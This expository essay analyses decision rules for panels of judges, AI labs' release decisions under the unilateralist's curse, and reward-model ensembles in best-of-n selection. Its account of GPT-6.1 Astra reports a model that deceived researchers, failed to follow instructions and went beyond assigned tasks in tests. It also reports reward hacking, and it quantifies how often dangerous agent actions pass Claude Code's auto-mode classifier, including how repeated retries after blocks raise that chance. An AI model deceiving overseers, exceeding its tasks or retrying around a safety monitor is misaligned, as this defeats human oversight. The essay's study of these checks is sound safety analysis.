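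These calculations all assume that a reviewer votes the same way under every rule. Sah argues that a judge in a polyarchy should typically set a stricter standard, because no later judge will catch a mistaken approval and some of the projects that arrive have already been rejected by another judge. Reviewers who know that one approval is enough can therefore offset part of the rule's leniency by being stricter, even if they don't know whether anyone has already refused a particular system.

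An any-approval rule is also less dangerous if each approval is harder to obtain. Sah and Stiglitz describe a polyarchy of hierarchies, in which any one of several units can accept a project, but only if all its members agree. With two teams of two reviewers, each as accurate as the five above, 2.0 percent of bad systems pass and 3.6 percent of good ones fail. Both rates are well below a single reviewer's 10 percent.

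*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests the choice of quorum on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models checked claims against evidence, checked mathematical solutions, reviewed code and judged whether answers were true. Li and Hai estimated each model's approval rates on half of the items, chose quorums for several values of K, and measured the cost on the other half. Majority voting had a cost of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the quorum from the approval rates and K, as if the votes were independent, reduced this to 52.50. Allowing for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77, so more than four-fifths of the improvement required no knowledge of how the models' mistakes were related.

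### Screens and appeals in which either stage can clear an item

Some procedures that look like double checks work as any-approval rules. Suppose a fast screen examines every item, and a careful reviewer examines only the items it flags. An item goes through if either stage clears it. If each stage misses 10 percent of the dangerous items it examines, the screen lets through 10 percent and the reviewer lets through a tenth of the remaining 90 percent, for a total of 19 percent. This is the polyarchy's p(2 − p) again, with p = 0.1. The benefit is fewer false alarms. If each stage wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless items it examines, only 1 percent of harmless items are stopped.

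Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measurements of such a procedure. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a user's behalf. In auto mode, a quick filter blocks or allows each action, and a slower classifier that reasons step by step reconsiders only the blocked ones. Adding the second stage reduced the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent on only 52 real cases, and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

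On the real cases, the second stage removed false alarms for 8.1 percent of harmless actions but let through another 10.4 percent of dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile if K is below about 0.78. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, this means a missed danger must be less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block.

Actions on a list of safe tools and edits to files within the project skip both the filter and the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may try another approach, though Anthropic instructs it to look for a safer path instead of working around the block. The session stops for human attention after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If an agent kept attempting something dangerous and each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed 43 percent of the time. Attempts at the same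 goal are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

**One-way appeals** have the same effect. Suppose a developer can appeal a refusal to a second reviewer, but nobody can appeal an approval. A bad system then passes if either reviewer approves it. If each reviewer independently approves 10 percent of bad systems and refuses 10 percent of good ones, and the developer appeals every refusal, wrong approvals rise from 10 to 19 percent and wrong refusals fall from 10 to 1 percent.

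How much this matters depends on how many people appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Appeals can only reduce the number of bans, because users whose accounts Anthropic wrongly left open have no reason to appeal. But users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If refused developers appealed that rarely, wrong approvals in the two-reviewer example would rise only from 10 to 10.3 percent. A developer with a finished model to sell, however, has a stronger reason to appeal than a banned user does.

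An organization can remove this bias by giving approvals a second review too and asking a third reviewer to settle any disagreement. This is equivalent to a majority vote of three reviewers. The rate of each kind of mistake falls to 2.8 percent, and each system needs 2.18 reviews on average.

### When any alarm stops the system

The opposite design requires unanimous approval, so any one judge can stop a system. With the five reviewers, it approves only one in 100,000 bad systems, but it stops 41 percent of the good ones.

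False alarms accumulate as an organization adds judges. If each judge wrongly objects to 10 percent of good systems, ten judges stop 65 percent of them and twenty stop 88 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent with twenty judges, each could wrongly object to only about 0.5 percent of good systems. Even a very accurate panel will often disagree if it is large. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when twenty independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet at least two advisers are on each side in 61 percent of cases.

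The same thing happens when one judge checks many actions. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 250 harmless actions would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Anthropic notes that ending the session at every false alarm would be a serious problem for long tasks, so it lets the agent continue after a block.

A false alarm does less harm if it leads to further investigation instead of a final refusal. This raises K and strengthens the case for letting any judge raise an alarm. But somebody has to investigate the alarms, and when bad systems are rare, most of that work is wasted. If 0.1 percent of systems are bad, the five reviewers stop about 409 good systems for every bad one.

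People who see many harmless warnings pay less attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and approved or refused its actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code.

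In the study, testers and auto mode both blocked 137 commands, only auto mode blocked 800, and only testers blocked 6. If either could stop a command, they would catch 89.6 percent, barely more than auto mode by itself. If both had to object, they would catch 13.0 percent. A company that lets a tired employee dismiss any alarm is using the second rule, because however sensitive the alarm is, the employee must also object to stop a command.

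### What correlated votes do to these figures

The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught only 6.

Li and Hai model such overlap by assuming that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the judges share. Among openly available models from different developers, these scores had an average correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, their model gives the following figures for the five reviewers.

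| Approvals needed | Wrong approvals, independent votes | Wrong approvals, correlation 0.6 | Wrong refusals, independent votes | Wrong refusals, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 27% | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 13% | 0.046% | 3.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 6.5% | 0.86% | 6.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 13% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 41% | 27% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, the any-approval rule passes fewer bad systems, but also fewer good ones. Correlation similarly reduces the shift in numerical scores. Unanimity passes about a thousand times as many bad systems as it would if errors were independent. The majority rule passes more bad systems and rejects more good ones, and adding reviewers helps little, because even an unlimited number would still be wrong 4.9 percent of the time. In the two-stage screen, misses would fall from 19 to 16 percent,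 but false alarms would rise from 1 to 3.9 percent.

The best quorum changes too. Five approvals are now only about 70 times as likely for a good system as for a bad one, compared with 59,049 times if the reviewers were independent. Approvals from just two independent reviewers would be slightly stronger evidence, with a ratio of 81. If 10 percent of systems are bad and a wrong approval is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, K is 111, so even unanimous approval is too weak to justify a release, and the organization should refuse every system until it has better evidence. If 0.1 percent of systems are bad and the two errors are equally harmful, even five refusals are too weak to justify stopping a system.

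Li and Hai found a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated votes by one model, so five such votes usually provide about as much information as one. Different models can also fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The correlation between judges' votes can also differ between good and bad systems. A bad system might have a hidden flaw that no judge tests for, while good systems cause only scattered, unrelated objections. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges whose votes are more strongly correlated for bad cases. In that example, approval by all nine is weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight, because unanimous approval more often comes from a shared mistake.

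## Release when any one lab approves

A quorum rule works only if someone can count the votes and enforce the result. No one does this for the labs that build the most capable AI models. Each lab decides on its own releases, and one lab's refusal does not bind the others. The most optimistic lab can therefore release a model that every other lab would withhold, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

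Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze situations like this, in which several people or organizations can each take a step that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Because their judgments differ, somebody is likely to go ahead even when the step is harmful. One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced it but held back. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin decided that a few rabbits would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

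### How the risk grows with the number of labs

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a project has a true value, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of n agents estimates this value with an independent error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. As with five reviewers under an any-approval rule, the chance that at least one of them wrongly approves a harmful project is

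P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a single agent wrongly approves the project, which depends on how harmful the project is. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1. An agent then wrongly approves it when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrongful release for this project, a less harmful one and a more harmful one.

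| Agents able to act | True value −0.5 | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% | 24% |

At least one agent nearly always goes ahead with a slightly harmful project. Very harmful projects get through less often, but adding agents raises their risk by a larger factor. Going from one agent to twelve roughly triples the chance of a wrongful release for a project with a value of −0.5 and raises it more than tenfold for one with a value of −2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also covers twelve developers' safety policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though not all of those developers build frontier models.

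### Thresholds, votes and other remedies

An agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Like Thaler's rational bidder, it asks what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, because its decision changes the outcome only when everyone else holds back.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for agents who expect true values to average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and whose errors have the same spread. A lone agent should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Each of two agents should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. If one of the four has an estimate of exactly 1, that estimate alone implies an expected value of 0.5, halfway between the estimate and zero, because true values and errors have the same spread. But the agent's decision matters only if the other three estimates are all below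 1, and allowing for that lowers the expected value to zero.

The same method gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five agents. The next table compares this threshold with the other remedies that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, using their assumptions about errors.

| How five agents decide | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
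| One designated agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each requires an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their information | 1% | 99% |

Pooling information gives the best results but is often impractical. Agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is what they are afraid to release. They can also still disagree after seeing all the same facts. A majority vote does nearly as well as pooling and gives a wildly optimistic agent no more influence than any other voter, but the losers must respect the result.

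Letting one designated agent decide removes the bias toward action but leaves everyone exposed to that agent's mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest agent, a deliberately arbitrary choice. Agents who cannot hold a vote can instead go ahead only if they believe most of the others would vote in favor.

Scientists have sometimes managed to coordinate. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for continuing the work.

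The bias reverses when any one agent can block a project. If each of five such agents has a 16 percent chance of rejecting a project with a true value of +1, the project fails 58 percent of the time. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may come from honest disagreement about the common good. An agent with a veto should lean toward consent. The same calculation with the signs reversed shows that each of four such agents should object only if its estimate is below −1.

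### Who decides at the AI labs

The leading labs' safety policies leave release decisions inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that company's April 2026 policy, finds that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

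Much can depend on one lab's judgment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of September 1, 2026, the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework, and also decided which safeguards would be enough to release it.

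Later that month OpenAI refused to release a newer model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the *Wall Street Journal* and adds that OpenAI had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

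Only OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Astra, so its refusal was enough to block that model. But a rival that had a model with similar abilities and faults could still approve it for public release. By explaining its decision publicly, OpenAI shared some of its evidence with rivals, which is a weak form of pooling information.

Two months later, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Like OpenAI's refusal, the pause applied only to the company that chose it.

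A mistaken release does less damage if the lab can undo it. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, although harm may occur before anyone notices the problem. If the lab lets people download the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies, so its decision is final for everyone. A lab therefore has more reason to raise its threshold for approval when it is considering publishing weights than when it is offering limited access through its own servers.

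### What happens when a rival goes first

A lab that holds back may reconsider once a less careful rival has released something similar. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework update that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would make the adjustment only if it concluded that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

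Critics of this clause include Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Suppose five labs have models that could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Four believe that safeguards should block at least 99 percent of requests for such help. The fifth honestly believes that the danger is small and that 80 percent is enough. If all five policies contain a clause like OpenAI's, the following could happen.

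1. The fifth lab releases its model with safeguards that block 80 percent of dangerous requests.
2. A second lab confirms that a weakly protected model is now available. It asks how much harm its own model would add if it blocked 81 percent. Attackers can already use the fifth lab's model, so the additional harm looks small.
3. The second lab announces the adjustment and releases its model. It has met every condition, including the one that its safeguards be more protective than the rival's.
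4. The other three labs reason in the same way.

All five models now block about 80 percent of dangerous requests, although four of the five labs thought 99 percent was necessary. The most permissive lab has set the standard for the industry. The clause does not allow the labs to go below that lab's level, but if that lab relaxes its safeguards again, the others may follow.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If four more labs follow the first, and each one's model raises the yearly chance of a severe attack by one percentage point, together they raise it by four points, even though each lab might consider its own contribution too small to matter.

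Without such a clause, a lab's overoptimism about its safeguards would mainly affect its own model. The clause lets that mistake lead other labs to release their models too, even if they had judged the risk correctly. They can do this without changing their minds about how dangerous the models are, because the rival's release changes the baseline against which they measure the harm of their own.

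OpenAI's wording permits an adjustment and does not require one, so a lab could still keep its original standard.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping its models' risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The version that took effect in July, still listed as current in December (Anthropic, 2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

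If Anthropic develops a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, again delaying if necessary. The case that most resembles the unilateralist's curse is one in which at least one competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no firm promise to wait in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

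In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the new policy, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, points out that earlier versions also let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The change was therefore smaller than it may seem to readers who thought the old commitments were binding.

Google DeepMind has also argued that one lab's precautions depend on what others do. In a February 2025 announcement about its framework, the company called it vital for all frontier developers to work together on stronger security (Google DeepMind, 2025).

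### The case for counting only the added risk

The usual defense of rival-release clauses is that a lab should consider its *marginal risk*, the risk its own decision adds. If criminals can already use a rival's model for an attack, withholding a second model with the same ability may not prevent the attack, and the cautious lab loses customers and income. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

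This argument is persuasive when the rival's model is comparable, is already in use and cannot be recalled. It is weaker when the cautious lab's model is more capable, cheaper or easier to use, because its release would add attackers or make existing ones more effective. It is also weaker if the rival's model is still on company servers. A government could order the rival to withdraw it, or the rival might do so after discovering the harm, but withdrawal would achieve less if four similar models were by then available elsewhere.

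The argument is most dangerous when labs apply it to releases that have not happened yet. Two labs might each prefer to wait, but if each expects the other to release soon, both could decide that waiting is pointless. OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring an actual release and a check that the risks have changed. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its having a lead, so it can end earlier, once a competitor is likely to develop such a model soon.

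Anthropic adds other safeguards. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these reports as a way for the company to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even when it goes ahead with a release. Such a warning could help a government decide to act, but it does not by itself prevent a release.

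A strict lab can also lead its rivals to become stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If a competitor finds a significantly better way to reduce risk at a similar cost, Anthropic's policy promises a serious effort to match it. Amodei has an interest in believing that his company improves the others, and he also describes the commercial race to the bottom as very real.

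### What a regulator's veto changes

A government that can block releases can replace the any-approval rule with one that requires approval from both a lab and the regulator. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of the US Congress have made three proposals that would give the government that power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None had become law as of December 4.

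Suppose the regulator's errors are as large as each lab's and independent of them. With five labs, at least one approves a harmful model with a true value of −1 in 58 percent of cases. The regulator wrongly agrees in 16 percent of those, so the chance of a wrongful release falls to about 9 percent. But the regulator also blocks 16 percent of models with a true value of +1, and some lab would otherwise have released nearly all of these. Whether the regulator's check is worthwhile depends on how common harmful models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, as with the choice of a quorum.

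The regulator helps less if it shares the labs' errors, for example because it relies on their test results. It also needs to be consistent. If each lab submits its own version of a harmful model and the regulator's errors are independent from one review to the next, the chance that at least one version gets through rises from 9 to 12 percent, because the labs have more opportunities to get a favorable verdict.

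The proposals also differ in what happens when the government does nothing. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the developer would have to wait. Where developers may release unless the government objects, silence counts as approval. If the regulator in such a system examined only half the models, harmful ones in the example would get through 34 percent of the time.

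None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer that wanted to offer a model nationwide might need to satisfy several authorities, any of which could stop it.

### Why national rules recreate the problem

A national regulator can restrain the labs in its own country. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that when agents follow national laws on an international issue, the country that judges the project most favorably decides whether it goes ahead. Suppose each of twenty countries has one lab and one regulator, with independent errors of the size assumed above. In any single country, the lab and the regulator both approve a harmful model with a true value of −1 only 2.5 percent of the time, but there is a 40 percent chance that both approve it in at least one of the twenty. If that country's lab publishes the weights, people everywhere can download them.

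Governments can then repeat the labs' argument about marginal risk. A country with strict rules may see little benefit in stopping its own companies when a foreign model with the same abilities is already available. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonize their rules, including standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks for harmonized frameworks and international collaboration. Amodei supports coordination with China on safety but opposes a general pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

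Giving every country a veto would create the opposite problem, blocking too many good models. If any of the twenty could block a release, at least one would wrongly do so in 97 percent of cases where the model's true value was +1. A majority vote or a shared regulator would avoid both extremes, but countries would have to accept decisions they disagree with.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a project to cool the Earth's climate. Four of five countries agree to vote on the project and respect the outcome, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might reasonably exclude the fifth from the vote, since it would influence their decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. But excluding it would not stop it from going ahead.

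### How well the model fits AI labs

The model assumes that every agent cares only about the common good and that the agents' errors are independent. AI labs also want revenue and prestige, and they watch one another closely. A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the conclusion no longer follows if the agents have different values or incentives.

Commercial motives probably make wrongful releases more common, though they also make the calculation less exact. Suppose the prospect of profit raises every lab's estimate by half a standard deviation. With five labs and a true value of −1, the chance of a wrongful release rises from 58 to 84 percent. Under a majority vote, it rises from 3 to 17 percent. Labs that raised their thresholds only enough to correct for the curse would still release too much.

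Correlated errors weaken the curse, just as they weaken the any-approval bias on a panel of judges. If the five labs are unbiased but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, at least one wrongly approves the harmful project 38 percent of the time, still more than twice the risk from a single lab.

Watching rivals can make a lab either more or less cautious. If four labs with comparable models have all decided not to release them, the fifth has good reason to suspect that its own estimate is too optimistic, but only if it knows about the refusals and the reasons for them. A visible release may encourage other labs to follow, even if the first lab was mistaken.

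### When mavericks are right

Many people who are now admired acted against the judgment of those around them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the US war in Vietnam. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those colleagues.

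"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives three replies to the objection that unilateral action has often done good. First, people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Second, the right voters might include more than the people able to act. For example, many Americans outside the government might have voted for Ellsberg to publish the Pentagon Papers. Third, even if unilateral action has done more good than harm overall, this need not count against the paper's argument. Past societies often discouraged independent action too strongly, and the curse's bias toward action may have partly corrected for that. Where fewer such pressures remain, as the paper suggests is now true in science, the same bias can do more harm.

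*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that these pressures have not gone away. People still conform to their friends and group, institutions still punish dissenters, and finding better ways of doing things is still hard. The essay concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most areas, and that people who want to stop a project should argue from its specific harms. It makes an exception for areas that need particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology, but says the dangers there are widely understood and unilateral action by altruists is at most a minor factor.

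GPT-6.1 Astra can attack well-protected computer systems, so at least some AI releases come close to that exception. Altruism also matters less than the essay suggests, because a lab with mixed motives can make the same mistake. The essay's demand for specific harms is easier to accept. OpenAI held back Astra because of faults it had observed in tests, and that kind of evidence is more useful to another lab than knowing only that OpenAI disagreed.

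Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of them fail.

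Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong thinks future AI belongs to all three groups, though the AI of 2016 did not. Ten years later, labs are releasing models they consider capable of severe harm, while the US bills that would let a regulator stop them are still proposals.

Conformity can also give more power to those who already have it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to existing institutions sometimes means deferring to biased ones. A commenter on the forum essay imagines a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinions from one guru. Any act the guru dislikes then looks unilateral, even if the other 10 percent reached the opposite view independently and from many different starting points. In the terms used for panels of judges, the guru's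 followers have an effective number of one. The commenter recommends that people form opinions independently but combine many of them before taking important actions.

The choice of voters raises the same concern. If only the labs able to build a frontier model could vote on its release, a few companies would decide for billions of people. Their votes might also lean toward release, because people who thought such models too dangerous may never have tried to build one. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for technology in general but leave open whether everyone affected should vote or only those competent to judge the risks.

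## Best-of-n selection against a group of reward models

It is easier to decide who should get a vote when one developer controls the whole procedure. In best-of-n selection, the developer chooses how many answers its language model writes and which reward models score them. Using several reward models seems an obvious precaution, since one may catch a mistake that another misses.

An *inner rule* combines the reward models' scores for each candidate answer into one score, and an *outer rule* keeps the candidate with the highest combined score. However strict the inner rule is, the outer rule still takes a maximum. Even if the inner rule takes each candidate's lowest score, the program keeps the candidate whose lowest score is highest, which favors answers that all the models happened to overrate.

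### Four ways to combine the scores

*Mean scoring* averages the models' scores. *Worst-case scoring* uses the lowest score, as a unanimity rule does. *Median scoring* uses the middle score, which with five models is the same as a quorum of three. *Mean-minus-deviation scoring* subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, so an answer loses points when the models disagree about it.

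Some of these rules need the reward models to score on a common scale. Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which teaches them how far apart two scores should be but not their absolute level. One model might score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do. This doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean, but the lowest score would nearly always come from that model, so the other four would hardly affect a rule that uses the lowest score. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a term to the training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

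### Sixteen answers and five reward models

Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and five reward models score each one. Every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. No rule can choose a better answer, so the winner's score measures only how much the procedure overstates the answer's quality.

The table gives this overstatement for 4, 16 and 100 candidates. Its last column covers a different case, in which the 16 answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, a random pick would average 0 and a perfect pick 1.77.

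| Inner rule | Overstatement, 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 100 candidates | Winner's true quality when 16 answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model only | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| Highest of five | 1.87 | 2.43 | 3.04 | 1.43 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.61 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| Mean minus deviation | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.56 |
| Lowest of five | −0.50 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 1.50 |

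If the highest of the five scores counts, the program in effect picks the largest of 80 errors, which averages 2.43. Averaging the five scores instead divides the typical error by √5, so the overstatement falls from 1.77 with one score to 0.79.

Worst-case scoring nearly removes the bias here only because two errors happen to cancel at these numbers of reward models and candidates. Each answer's lowest score is on average 1.16 below its true value, and picking the best of 16 such scores adds back 1.10. With four candidates the winner's score is too low, and with a hundred it is too high again. A developer that doubled the number of candidates to improve its answers would also change the bias.

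The program can also choose poorly when the winning score is only slightly overstated. In the last column, worst-case scoring does worse than the mean, although its winning score is closer to the truth in the example with equally good answers. Worst-case scoring uses only the lowest of five scores, so one score that is much too low can eliminate an excellent answer.

Rare, very large errors can reverse this ranking. Suppose each model independently scores one answer in a hundred 20 points too high. With 16 answers and five models, the chance of at least one such error is 55 percent. The error raises that answer's mean score by four points, which is usually enough for it to win. The median rises that much only if at least three models make the error on the same answer, which happens about once in 100,000 answers. The lowest score rises that much only if all five do, which happens once in ten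 billion. Worst-case scoring therefore works best against extreme errors that the models make independently, although mean scoring works best against ordinary errors.

### Using the number of judges to set the bias

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, has the same structure. In Q-learning, a common method, the program estimates the long-run value of each action. It updates an estimate by adding the reward it just received to the highest estimate among the actions available next. That highest estimate is usually too high, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier actions.

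Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep N estimates of each action instead of one. The program takes the lowest estimate for each action and then the highest of these across actions, which matches worst-case scoring followed by best-of-n. Their theorem covers M actions of equal value, with independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ. The average bias is

γτ × (1 − 2t), where t = M/(M + 1/N) × (M − 1)/(M − 1 + 1/N) × … × 1/(1 + 1/N)

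Here γ is the discount that the program applies to future rewards. With 16 actions, the bias in units of γτ is +0.88 for one estimator, +0.30 for three, +0.10 for four, −0.05 for five and −0.33 for eight. With 100 actions, five estimators leave a bias of +0.27, so choosing among more actions again requires a stricter check.

Zero estimation bias is not always best. Lan and colleagues built a small test in which one path led to eight actions with highly random rewards. Overestimating those rewards encouraged the program to explore that path, which helped when the average reward there was good and hurt when it was bad. They also added random noise to the rewards in a standard task of driving a car out of a valley. Their method was more robust to increasing noise than three alternatives, including ordinary Q-learning.

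The size of the bias matters more in Q-learning than in best-of-n selection, because Q-learning uses each estimate to compute others. In best-of-n selection, subtracting two points from every candidate's score leaves the same winner.

### Errors the reward models share

So far, each model's errors have been independent of the others'. Now suppose all five models also share an error on each of the 16 equally good answers, again with a standard deviation of 1. For example, they might all overrate one answer because it is long and confident.

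No inner rule in the table removes this error, because the error shifts all five scores for an answer by the same amount. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help either, because the spread of the scores doesn't change. Averaging over an unlimited number of models would eliminate their individual errors, but the winner's score would still be 1.77 too high.

Combining models can make the program more likely to select answers with a large shared error. With one model, the winner's score is overstated by 2.50 on average, half from shared error (1.25) and half from the model's own error. With the mean of five models, the total overstatement falls to 1.93 because the models' own errors contribute less, but the winner's shared error rises to 1.61. Worst-case scoring reduces the total to 0.94 only because the lowest of the models' own errors pulls every score down, and the winner's shared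 error still averages 1.50.

Afrin and Shihab distinguish this from equal leniency toward all responses to a prompt, which leaves the winner unchanged. An error that differs between candidates can change the winner, and sampling more candidates makes a large error of this kind more likely.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for language models trained to earn high reward scores. As a developer averages more reward models, the trained model's true quality approaches the level it would reach if the developer optimized for the average score across all such reward models. The gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of reward models averaged. The developer gets the model it wanted if the average across all such reward models is correct, but if that average is biased, adding reward models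 only brings the developer closer to the biased result.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

Researchers had often seen answers get worse when optimized too hard for a reward model's score, but measuring this with human ratings was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for checking. They treated the gold model's score as true quality, so they could measure quality for as many answers as they liked.

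As the number of candidates grew, the small models' scores for the winners kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The paper calls this *overoptimization*, and many others call it reward hacking.

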